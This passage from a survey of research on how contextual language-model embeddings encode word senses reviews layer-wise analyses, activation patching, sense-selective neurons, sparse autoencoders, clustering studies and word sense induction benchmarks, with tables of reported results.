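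Standardisation corrects for the rogue dimensions by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary on the same scale. After standardisation, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. Some of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers was therefore an artefact of the measure. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the rogue dimensions and found that the results were extremely sensitive to them.

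Their measurements also affect how the 5% figure should be interpreted. Ethayarajh took it to be an upper limit on how well a static embedding could replace a word's contextual vectors. But if a set of vectors have equal lengths and an average cosine of *c*, one fixed direction accounts for at least a share *c* of their total squared length. In BERT's 11th layer even random words have an average cosine of about 0.5, so that share must be around half or more. A figure below 5% can only describe the variation around a word's average vector. It is good evidence against a fixed vector for each sense, but it does not show that the average vector would be a poor substitute for the contextual ones.

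Researchers still disagree about why the cone arises and whether it is harmful. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in models that work with characters, images or sound, so word frequencies cannot be the whole explanation. Bernas and colleagues point out that vectors may be unable to form clusters and also spread out perfectly evenly, and that some earlier conclusions relied on fragile measures. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared nineteen programs that turn text into vectors and found that oversized dimensions still distort cosine similarity in many of them. Measures that compare the ranks of the numbers avoid this because one huge value cannot dominate them.

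### Distance between senses from layer to layer

Self-similarity covers all of a word's occurrences, whatever their sense. To find where in a model the senses separate, researchers compare occurrences known to have different senses. Using this approach with BERT and similar models, Loureiro and colleagues found that the quality of sense information rises and falls across the layers. In the examples they examined, the gap between the correct sense of a word and the incorrect ones was clearest in the middle layers, and the final layers resembled the first layers more than the middle ones.

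Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a similar pattern in three GPT-type models of very different sizes. They used pairs of sentences for about 160 homonyms, such as *bark*, and about 90 words with an older and a newer related meaning, such as *mouse*. At each layer they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors. The table gives the mean distances for the homonyms in GPT-2 and the median distances in the other two models.

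| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, although in Qwen the distance rose again in the final layer. The words with related meanings showed the same pattern.

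The predictions did not. The researchers applied the model's final prediction step to the vector at every layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This technique is known as the logit lens. They then compared the two resulting sets of next-word probabilities, P and Q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)],

where *i* runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are the same, and it grows as they differ. For homonyms in GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers. In the two larger models it was also highest at the end.

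Vectors can move closer together while their predictions move apart because the prediction step gives some directions more weight than others. In the earlier example, (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) had a cosine of 0.99. Suppose the prediction step ignores the third number and multiplies the other two by 10 to get scores for the words *loan* and *shore*. The first vector then gives scores of 10 and 0, and the second gives 0 and 10. After exponentials turn these scores into probabilities, *loan* has a probability of more than 0.9999 for the first vector, and *shore* has the same probability for the second.

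Scott and colleagues suggest that this explains a puzzling result from 2024. Luca Capone and colleagues asked language models to rate how similar the meanings of polysemous words were. The models' ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings but correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own vectors.

### Swapping vectors between sentences

A difference between two vectors may not affect the model's output. Scott and colleagues tested for an effect using activation patching. They ran the model on one sentence and saved the vector at the target position in a given layer. Then they ran it on the other sentence, replaced the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the saved vector determines the output, the predictions should switch to those the model makes for the first sentence.

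The researchers counted how many of the ten most probable next words matched that sentence. For homonyms in GPT-2, the match was 34% after a swap in the early layers, 77–79% in the middle layers and 96–97% in the late layers. In Llama it rose from about 30% to 95%, and in Qwen from 24% to 95%. An early swap has little effect because the later layers can draw on the surrounding words again and restore the original reading. After a late swap, few layers remain to do this.

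The late vectors thus still contain the information needed for different predictions, even though their cosine similarity suggests that they have become more alike. In the last layer, this result follows from the model's design. A GPT-type model predicts the next word only from the last layer's vector at the current position, so replacing that vector necessarily replaces the prediction. The results for the middle layers are more informative because they show that, well before the last layer, a single vector carries most of the information that makes the two predictions different.

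Some of the sentences make the results harder to interpret, because the vectors of GPT-type models do not reflect later words. The researchers used "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" with every model, but in a GPT-type model the vectors at *pen* must be identical in every layer. The same is true at *bank* in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", a pair they give as an example for the swapping experiment. In other pairs, such as "The dog bark scares people" and "The tree bark feels rough", the decisive word comes before the ambiguous one.

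Scott and colleagues also ran a control on Llama to test how much of the distance was due to word order. They measured how far the vector of *cat* moved between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers, the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, so word order alone cannot explain the homonym distances. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, unlike most of the homonym pairs. A stricter control would use two differently worded sentences in which *bank* has the same meaning.

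### No single best layer

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, made that comparison. They took 100 English homonyms with two meanings each and had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each meaning. For every layer of each model they calculated

D = (similarity within a meaning) − (similarity between meanings).

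They measured similarity by angles in degrees rather than by cosines, and subtracted a baseline for random words from both terms. A score of 0 means that two occurrences with different meanings are as similar as two with the same meaning. The highest possible score is 90. The table shows the best layer in English for some of their 21 models.

| Model | Context available | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
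| DeBERTa-v3-large | both sides | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| BERT-large | both sides | 15 of 24 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | preceding text | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | preceding text | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | preceding text | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | preceding text | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | preceding text | 8 of 28 | 15.1 |

The scores of the Llama and Qwen models rose quickly and then declined, which broadly agrees with Scott and colleagues, although the peak came earlier. GPT-2 XL separated homonyms best in its final layer, so senses are not always clearest in the middle of a transformer. For the newer models, however, both studies suggest that the last layer is a poor choice for distinguishing senses with cosines or angles. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used probes to test ten models for 58 features of word meaning that psychologists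 study, and similarly found that the final layer was rarely the best source.

DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with 434 million parameters, scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. This is probably because DeBERTa uses the text on both sides of a word to represent it. In a Llama model, a clue that comes after the word can affect only the vectors of later words, which this study did not measure. The GPT-type models' low scores therefore do not mean that they fail to understand the sentences. The smallest Qwen model also scored slightly higher than the two larger ones, so size did not consistently help.

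Part of the separation was grammatical. Half of the homonyms had meanings in different parts of speech, such as *fly* the insect and *fly* the verb, and the models separated these better than the rest. In English, grammar usually had its strongest effect in an earlier layer than the one with the best overall score. People, by contrast, seem to need more effort to process homonyms that cross parts of speech. Scores for Chinese homonyms were lower, at most 10.6, and the best layers often differed from those for English, even in the same model.

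### Word form against meaning

These comparisons show that occurrences with different senses move apart, but not how much the vectors still have in common just because the word is the same. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this by crossing two factors, whether two occurrences have the same word and whether they have the same meaning. *Plant* can serve as an illustration:

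| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *plant* (factory) and *plant* (factory) | *plant* (factory) and *plant* (living thing) |
| Different word | *plant* (factory) and *works* | *plant* (factory) and an unrelated word |

The researchers took sentences from SemCor for 407 nouns and verbs and found synonyms for 251 of them. They ran nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, and recorded the outputs of the neurons in the feed-forward networks. In all nine models, these outputs reflected a word's form more than its meaning. For example, *plant* the factory resembled *plant* the living thing more than it resembled *works*. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

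To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the full range between the most and the least similar condition:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning).

For example, if the cosines were 0.5 and 0.3 in the numerator and 0.6 and 0.2 in the denominator, R would be (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 0.5. A positive R means that word form contributes more to the similarity than meaning does, and an R of 0 means that they contribute equally.

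| Model | R in the first layer | Lowest R | R in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA (a relative of BERT) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The influence of word form fell by more than half between the first layer and the layer where it was lowest, which is consistent with the layers gradually replacing the static starting vector with information from the context. It did not reach zero in any layer of any model, and in ELECTRA it rose again towards the end. The comparison favours word form somewhat, because two uses of *plant* share exactly the same word, while *plant* and *works* share only roughly the same meaning. Still, the results also held on Wikipedia text. Removing 50 dimensions, less than 2% of the total, reversed the order of word form and meaning in GPT-2, which suggests that the signal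 for word form is strong but concentrated in a small part of the space.

### Neurons that distinguish senses

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for individual neurons that respond differently to the two senses of a word. For each neuron they calculated

S = |average output for sense A − average output for sense B| / standard deviation.

A neuron counted as sense-selective for that word if S was above 2, and as sense-blind if S was below 0.5 and the neuron was fairly active. In GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective. The highest share reported for any model was 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

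They then trained probes to identify a word's sense from the outputs of different groups of neurons in GPT-2. The probes were correct 91.1% of the time with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind ones. Guessing between two senses would be correct about 50% of the time. Probes could identify the word itself about 85% of the time from any of the three groups. So most neurons carry information about the word, but only a few clearly distinguish its senses.

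The gap between 91% and 42% is large partly because the researchers had sorted the neurons by how well they separated the senses. Another of their tests, on 20 ambiguous nouns in Wikipedia sentences, showed a smaller gap. Classifiers reached 89.8% with the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with the sense-blind ones. Under 1% of neurons separate senses clearly on their own, but the others can still be useful because a classifier can combine differences that are too small to notice in any one neuron.

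The selective neurons influence what the model predicts. Ait Hou and Hwa disabled 142 neurons at a time by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text worse. Disabling neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other sense. Disabling neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Disabling the same number of sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by less than 0.2 for either sense.

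### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Interpretability researchers use a term similar to polysemy, polysemanticity, for neurons rather than words. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons that it shares with other concepts, much as a static vector holds several senses of a word in one sum.

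A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks might store two unrelated concepts, or it might simply respond to the word *bank*. Ait Hou and Hwa applied a standard score for polysemanticity to their sentences, all of which contained ambiguous words. When a supposedly polysemantic neuron responded to two inputs, the inputs shared a word about 57% of the time. The share would be different on ordinary text, but the test shows that some apparent cases of superposition are responses to a word form.

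Sparse autoencoders are meant to split such mixtures in contextual vectors into directions that researchers call features, roughly as the sparse coding of Arora and colleagues did for static embeddings. Training penalises the total strength of the features, so that most are inactive for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one concept. If so, the two senses of *space* should activate different features.

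*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2. The test used 1,112 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which people judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In half the pairs, it did. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the strongest feature at the target word was the same in both sentences. In a sentence about astronauts, the strongest feature for *space* favoured output words such as *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*. In a sentence about a gap between someone's teeth, the strongest feature favoured *layout*, *occupied* and *vacated*.

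Not every example was so clear. For *ball* in the sense of a dance, the feature favoured *oons*, which would complete *balloons*, and other fragments unrelated to dancing. The researchers also acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

One measure was specificity, the proportion of pairs with different meanings in which the strongest features also differed. It rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onward. The researchers also compared the parts of one layer, the fourth, and found much higher specificity in the output of attention than in that of the feed-forward network. They conclude that deeper layers and attention contribute most to distinguishing senses.

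High specificity alone is weak evidence, because an autoencoder that picks features at random gets the highest score. It nearly always picks different features, even when the meaning is the same. The output of attention also had the lowest F1 score, which takes the pairs with the same meaning into account. Attention does bring in the context that distinguishes the senses, but its high specificity may largely reflect features that change with every sentence.

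Ait Hou and Hwa found that sparse autoencoders often fail to separate senses. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features that were active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. One GPT-2 feature, which an automatic labelling program had described as adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale, failed to separate the senses of 232 words, including *foot*, *church* and *dance*. An autoencoder with 128,000 features mixed senses about as often as one with 32,000. Minegishi and colleagues, however, got better results from larger autoencoders, although the improvement levelled off once the number of features reached about 64 times the length of the model's vectors.

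## Whether the occurrences of a word fall into groups by sense

The strong form of the claim about pre-trained models is that a word's occurrences fall into groups by sense. Occurrences with the same sense have similar vectors, and occurrences with different senses have less similar ones. Suppose x and y are the vectors of *bank* in two sentences about rivers, and z is its vector in a sentence about loans. Then

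cos(x, y) > cos(x, z) and cos(x, y) > cos(y, z).

Whether a word's occurrences fall into groups by sense is a stricter test than the layer scores of Ma and colleagues, which compare averages. An average difference can be positive even if many individual occurrences do not group by sense.

The test is uninformative for static embeddings. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so all the cosines are 1 and both inequalities fail, no matter how much information the vector holds about the two senses. A meaningful comparison has to combine the static vector with those of the surrounding words.

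### Separability and clusterability

Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, distinguish between separable and clusterable senses. A word's senses are separable if a classifier trained on labelled occurrences can draw a boundary between them, and clusterable if a program can group the occurrences by sense without labels.

Suppose that a word's vectors are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 10, with one sense below 5 and the other above. A cut at 5 separates the senses perfectly, but a clustering program would not find it, because the gap there is no wider than anywhere else. Vectors can also form tight groups that don't match the senses. For example, there might be one group for the singular and one for the plural, with both senses in each.

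Points are easy to separate in a space with many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can divide *d* + 1 points into two groups in any way, unless the points line up in some special way. The smaller BERT model's vectors have 768 dimensions, and most words have far fewer than 769 labelled occurrences, so a linear classifier could fit even random labels. It therefore has to be tested on occurrences that were not in its training data. Yenicelik and colleagues did this and also compressed the vectors to between 10 and 100 dimensions.

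A common measure of how well a set of groups fits the vectors is the silhouette coefficient. For each occurrence, it compares *a*, the average distance to the other members of its own group, with *b*, the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A coefficient near 1 means that the occurrence is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative coefficient means that it is closer to another group. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that the coefficient measures how the model itself arranges the vectors, whereas a probe measures what a trained classifier can extract from them. They warn against computing the coefficient for three or more senses at once, and instead compare two at a time. If the electric and ocean senses of *current* lie close together,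 each lowers the other's score, and the sense in *current account* looks well separated by comparison.

### Copying the sense of the nearest neighbour

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, tested whether occurrences of a word with similar vectors share a sense. For each new occurrence, they found the labelled occurrence with the most similar vector and copied its sense. They compared BERT with ELMo and Flair. Flair combines each word's static vector with the output of two networks that read the text letter by letter, one forwards and one backwards. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on four standard tests. The last row shows the result of always choosing the word's most common sense.

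| | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 | SemEval-2007, broad senses | SemEval-2007, fine senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 45.9 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 52.6 |
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| Commonest sense | 54.8 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |

On the two Senseval tests, all three models easily beat the baseline of always choosing a word's most common sense, BERT by about 20 points. The training sentences supplied with these tests contain an average of 11 and 33 examples of each sense. The SemEval tests have no training sentences, so the labelled examples came from SemCor, which has about 7 per sense and contains different kinds of text. On SemEval with broad senses, BERT's lead over the baseline shrank to less than 3 points, and Flair and ELMo did no better than it.

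Wiedemann and colleagues conclude that the method works less well when examples are scarce, because the most similar vector may then be similar for reasons other than sense. The method also sometimes confused nouns with verbs. Restricting neighbours to the same part of speech raised BERT's score on the broad senses from 73.6 to 79.3.

In one error, the test sentence described guns standing all along a river bank. The nearest labelled sentence had a marine telling someone to get down behind a grass bank, which WordNet treats as a different sense (a long ridge rather than sloping land). The two sentences share a military setting, and the two senses are barely distinct. In another supposed error, the method matched two uses of *land bank*. The training sentence was labelled "financial institution", but both sentences seem to be about a property company's stock of land, so the mistake was probably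 in the label rather than the vectors.

High scores on this test do not establish the strong claim, because an occurrence needs only one close neighbour with the same sense. Scores could be high even if the occurrences of a sense were scattered over ten small groups. Wiedemann and colleagues remark that contextual vectors do not form neat spheres, even where the senses may be separable.

### Plots and averages

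Wiedemann and colleagues also plotted the vectors of *bank* for six of its senses. Flair scattered the senses across the whole plot. ELMo separated the main senses slightly, and only BERT grouped some of them into distinct clusters. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) includes similar plots, made from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per word. The vectors of *die* formed three clear clusters for three of its meanings. One cluster ran from sentences about few deaths at one end to sentences about many at the other.

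These plots are probably the best-known evidence for the strong claim, but they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. The methods used to make them, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep close neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Marques and colleagues recommend using plots only as illustrations and measuring separation in the full space.

Coenen and colleagues measured this by giving each new occurrence the sense with the nearest average vector in SemCor, as Loureiro and Jorge did. This is a stricter test than copying the sense of the nearest neighbour, because an average represents a sense well only if its occurrences lie roughly around one point. The F1 score was 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense and 70.1 for the same method with ELMo. The averages therefore carry information about senses, but the gain over choosing the most common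 sense is much smaller than one might expect from the plots.

To find a smaller space that holds the sense information, the researchers then trained a matrix to bring occurrences with the same sense closer together and push different senses apart. When it reduced the vectors from 768 dimensions to 128, accuracy was 71.2%, practically the same as before. They take this as a sign that BERT keeps sense information in its own subspace, separate from grammar. But a random matrix of the same size reached 69.6%, so almost any reduction to 128 dimensions keeps much of the information. The gap was wider at 16 dimensions, where the trained matrix scored 65.3% and the random one 61.0%.

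### Neighbours of rare senses

Most occurrences of a word have one of its common senses, so overall scores mostly reflect how well a model handles those senses. Gessler and Schneider (2021) therefore examined rare senses separately in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*. They took one occurrence of a word, ranked all its other occurrences by cosine similarity, and counted how many of the top 50 had the same sense. Their labels came from OntoNotes, a corpus labelled with WordNet senses that were merged until annotators could agree on them. They first tried SemCor but found its labels inconsistent.

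The table shows the average precision of the rankings, multiplied by 100, for words with fewer than 500 occurrences. A rare sense here is one that accounts for less than a quarter of a word's occurrences.

| | Rare senses | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 | 18.3 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 32.9 | 78.4 |
| BERT | 41.6 | 81.9 |
| Best possible score | 82.0 | 93.9 |

BERT ranked rare senses far better than chance but reached only about half of the best possible score. RoBERTa did clearly worse, although it has the same design as BERT, learned from about ten times as much text and does better on general language tests. The comparison puts GPT-2 at a disadvantage because Gessler and Schneider used plain cosines in the last layer, where GPT-2's vectors for random words are almost parallel, and because GPT-2 cannot use the words that follow the target.

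One query was a sentence in which someone was once *on* about 20 pills a day. Only 14 of the corpus's 1,728 occurrences of *on* had this sense of regularly taking a drug. BERT ranked four of the 14 at the top and two more in the top 50. The first three all contained "I was on", as the query did, but BERT missed others, including "high on drugs". The researchers conclude that BERT prioritised grammar. Close neighbours can therefore share a sense because they share a construction.

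### Words with one sense and words with many

Garí Soler and Apidianaki used sense labels to control which sentences they compared, not to train a classifier or choose a sense. From SemCor they took 418 words with one sense, with ten sentences for each, and 418 words with several senses. For each word with several senses, they made three sets of ten sentences: one in which every sentence had the same sense, one chosen at random, and one spread as evenly as possible over the word's senses. In the even sets, the most common sense made up 47% of the sentences, well below its share in the random sets.

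If BERT's vectors reflect senses, a word's self-similarity (the average cosine between its ten vectors) should fall as its occurrences mix more senses. It did in every layer. Words with only one sense scored highest, followed by polysemous words whose occurrences all had the same sense, then those whose occurrences were chosen at random, and finally those whose occurrences were spread evenly across senses. The last three groups contain the same words, so differences between words cannot explain their order.

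The gap between the first two sets is more surprising, because the vectors of polysemous words varied more even though neither set mixes senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki infer that BERT learned during training which words are polysemous, and that this affects their vectors even when all the sentences use a word in the same sense. Another possible explanation is that polysemous words are more frequent and occur in more varied sentences, whatever their sense.

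To check for such effects, they divided the polysemous words into those with two or three senses, four to six, and more than six. They then drew equal numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from each group, and in a separate test equal numbers of words from each frequency range. In English, the vectors of words with more senses still varied more, and the differences remained statistically significant in most layers. However, they ran these controls on the random sentences, so the other explanation could still account for the result for polysemous words in a single sense.

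They also trained a classifier to predict whether a word had one sense or several, using the cosines between its ten vectors. With BERT vectors it was correct for 79% of words, but a classifier that used only word frequency reached 77%. The test had 126 words, so the difference is about three words. The vectors were more useful for predicting which of four groups a word belonged to, ranging from one sense to more than six. The best BERT classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 41% for frequency and 25% for guessing.

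The results were weaker in French, Spanish and Greek. Models for these languages also gave more uniform vectors to words with one sense, but they distinguished less clearly between mixtures of senses. The French model predicted polysemy less well than word frequency did. The results may be weaker partly because a program had assigned the sense labels in these languages.

### How cleanly a word's uses divide

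Some words are easier to divide into senses than others. The uses of *rock* split neatly into stone and music, while many uses of *book* could refer to the object, its content or both. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested whether BERT's vectors reflect this difference. They used 56 words with ten sentences each. Annotators had rated how similar the word's meaning was in every pair of sentences. The researchers assumed that a word divides cleanly if the annotators' ratings for it agreed closely.

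They clustered the ten vectors of each word, chose the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette, and used that silhouette to estimate how cleanly the word divides. Its correlation with the annotators' agreement was 0.69 for BERT, 0.21 for ELMo, and 0.32 for vectors built from substitutes that people had suggested for the word. Clustering the human ratings themselves gave 0.80, a natural ceiling because the silhouette and the agreement then come from the same ratings.

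BERT's vectors form more distinct groups for words whose uses people find easy to tell apart. This is good evidence that grouping varies between words in a human-like way, although the reported result is for the best of BERT's 12 layers and a small set of words. The test does not check whether each group corresponds to one sense. It also could not show that a word has only one sense, because the program always divided the vectors into between two and ten clusters.

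### Groups that follow grammar and sentiment

Yenicelik and colleagues compared the groups with senses directly, using BERT's last layer and sense labels from SemCor. They first tested separability by training a linear classifier to distinguish a word's two most common senses. Its average accuracy was 74% when they compressed the vectors to 10 dimensions, 80% with 20 and 89% with 100. They balanced the two senses, so guessing would be right half the time. But few words have enough labelled examples for this test, and the averages cover only three of them, *was*, *one* and *is*. The researchers describe similar results for some other words.

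The clustering results were much worse. With their standard settings, none of the algorithms found distinct clusters, so the vectors seemed to form one continuous cloud. The researchers then tried up to 300 combinations of settings for each of five algorithms and compared the resulting clusters with the WordNet labels. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of occurrences are together in both groupings or separate in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The best algorithm reached 0.457, below the researchers' target of at least 0.7. This figure is optimistic, since they used the labels to choose the settings.

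The *arms* example that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite comes from this study. The best algorithm divided the word's occurrences into four groups, represented by these cases:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | A woman tries to move her handcuffed arms |
| 2 | A woman sweeps someone up into her arms and kisses him |
| 3 | The robotic arms of a space shuttle |
| 4 | The arms race of the 1950s and 1960s |

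The occurrences that refer to weapons form their own group, so the clustering found the main division between unrelated meanings. It also split the other occurrences into three groups, which the researchers attribute to sentiment (scared, loving and confident). Sentiment fits the first two groups well, but the third could equally reflect meaning, because it includes a robotic arm, which is not part of a body. Some clusters differed from their neighbours in syntax as well as meaning. Yenicelik and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors form regions of meaning that merge seamlessly into one another.

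A word's vector also varies with its position in the sentence. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022) compared the vectors of the same word in pairs of short phrases with nearly the same meaning. The two vectors were usually very similar, even for words with dozens of WordNet senses. This fits the claim that occurrences group by sense, although the paired phrases often share most of their words. Similarity tended to be lower when the word's position differed more between the phrases, with a correlation of −0.29. For *action* in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation", the cosine similarity was only 0.28. The word has the same meaning in both phrases but a different grammatical role.

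### Different meanings in similar sentences

If context determines so much of a vector, words with different meanings could have similar vectors when they appear in similar sentences. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, tested this using sets of three words in sentences, two with the same meaning and one with a different one. The two with the same meaning can be synonyms rather than the same word. A model passes if their vectors are the most similar pair, so random vectors would pass a third of the time. Garcia used only clear homonyms, such as *coach*, which can mean a bus or a trainer.

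To make the comparison fairer, Garcia also tested static embeddings with added context. One version averaged the fastText vectors of all the words in the sentence. Another added the vectors of grammatically linked words to the word's own vector. The table shows the share of English sets that each method passed when all three words had the same part of speech.

| Same meaning | Different meaning | BERT | fastText, word alone | fastText, sentence average | fastText, linked words |
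|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *coach* (bus), *coach* (bus) | *coach* (trainer) | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| *coach* (bus), *bus* | *trainer* | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| *coach* (bus), *bus* | *coach* (trainer) | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| *coach* (bus), *bus* | *bicycle*, in the same sentence as one of the others | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The first row directly tests the strong claim, and BERT passed almost every time. Static vectors with context did better than chance but scored far below BERT. The static vector of the word alone should never pass, because it is the same for all three occurrences. Its score of 0.31 presumably comes from sets that contain different forms of a word, such as a plural. The English data for this test covers only 14 homonyms and 52 sets, and BERT scored lower in Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, at 0.71 to 0.86.

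In the third row, word form and meaning conflict. BERT mostly followed meaning in English, but in the other three languages it passed only 29% to 41% of the time. There it usually followed the shared word form, as did the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa examined.

The last row reverses the ranking. The static vector for the word alone did better than BERT because the surrounding sentence cannot affect it. BERT often represented *coach* in "We're going to the airport by coach" as more similar to *bicycle* in "We're going to the airport by bicycle" than to *bus* in a different sentence. It also placed *match* in "He was watching a football match" closer to *stadium* in an otherwise identical sentence than to *game* in a different one. When Garcia added context to the static vectors, they did worse than BERT.

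This last test compares different words, so it does not directly show that two senses of one word overlap, but it does show that a contextual vector partly describes the sentence. BERT separates the senses of *coach* so well partly because buses and trainers usually appear in different sentences. Where two senses share a setting, as with the river bank and the grass bank in wartime, the sentences no longer help BERT tell them apart.

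### Finding senses without labels

Word sense induction, the practical version of clusterability, is the task of grouping a word's occurrences by meaning without a sense inventory and usually without knowing how many senses to expect. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) argues that earlier tests made the task look easier than it is. Those tests contained mostly polysemous words, so a program rarely had to recognise that a word has only one sense. The paper introduces a new test, drawn from SemCor, that keeps the natural proportions of single-sense and polysemous words. Its words have about 1.9 senses on average, and many have just one.

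They scored the groupings with a measure called B-cubed. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of occurrences with its sense that are in its group. The final score combines the average precision P and the average recall R:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a word occurs ten times, eight times in one sense and twice in another. Putting every occurrence into one group gives a recall of 1 and a precision of (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/10, or 0.68, so F is 0.81. If a program instead separates the two senses perfectly but also splits the common one into two groups of four, precision is 1, recall is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/10, or 0.6, and F is 0.75. This is lower than the score for a single group, even though the program separated the two senses.

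The table shows results on the development set, multiplied by 100. PolyLM, the model of Ansell and colleagues, learns several vectors for each word.

| Method | F |
|---|---|
| One group per word | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, larger version | 73.0 |
| Clustering the vectors of BERT-large | 71.1 |
| Clustering substitutes suggested by BERT | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 64.2 |
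| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 59.7 |
| One group per occurrence | 24.1 |

No method beat the rule of putting all of a word's occurrences in one group, except narrowly on verbs, which have the most senses. For verbs, clustering BERT's vectors scored 65.8 and the single group scored 65.7. On an older test from SemEval-2013, with mostly polysemous words, PolyLM beat the single group by 66.7 to 61.2. The result also depends on the measure. On the SemEval-2010 test, PolyLM scored 43.6 on V-measure and the single group scored 0, but on B-cubed the single group led by 64.1 to 49.2.

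To test the large language models, the researchers put all of a word's sentences into one prompt and asked the model to give each a sense number. The Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences, and all three models sometimes refused or asked for a list of senses. The researchers did not try smaller batches or asking the model to list the senses first. All three models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about newer ones. The scores also measure how well a model follows a long instruction, which is separate from how its internal vectors are arranged.

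Adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word improved clustering, raising the score for BERT-large from 71.1 to 73.6. On separate test data, this method scored 74.0, just below the 74.4 from putting all of a word's occurrences in a single group. Only methods that used Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, beat the single group on all the words together. The best of them scored 76.0 on the test data. It retrained BERT on Wiktionary's example sentences, kept examples of the same dictionary sense together, and took the number of groups from the dictionary.

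With the original BERT and 150 extra sentences per word, taking the number of groups from Wiktionary instead of the silhouette score was alone enough to raise the development score from 73.3 to 74.4. Part of the difficulty is therefore deciding how many groups to make, which the arrangement of the vectors does not determine.

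## Whether models tell related senses from unrelated ones

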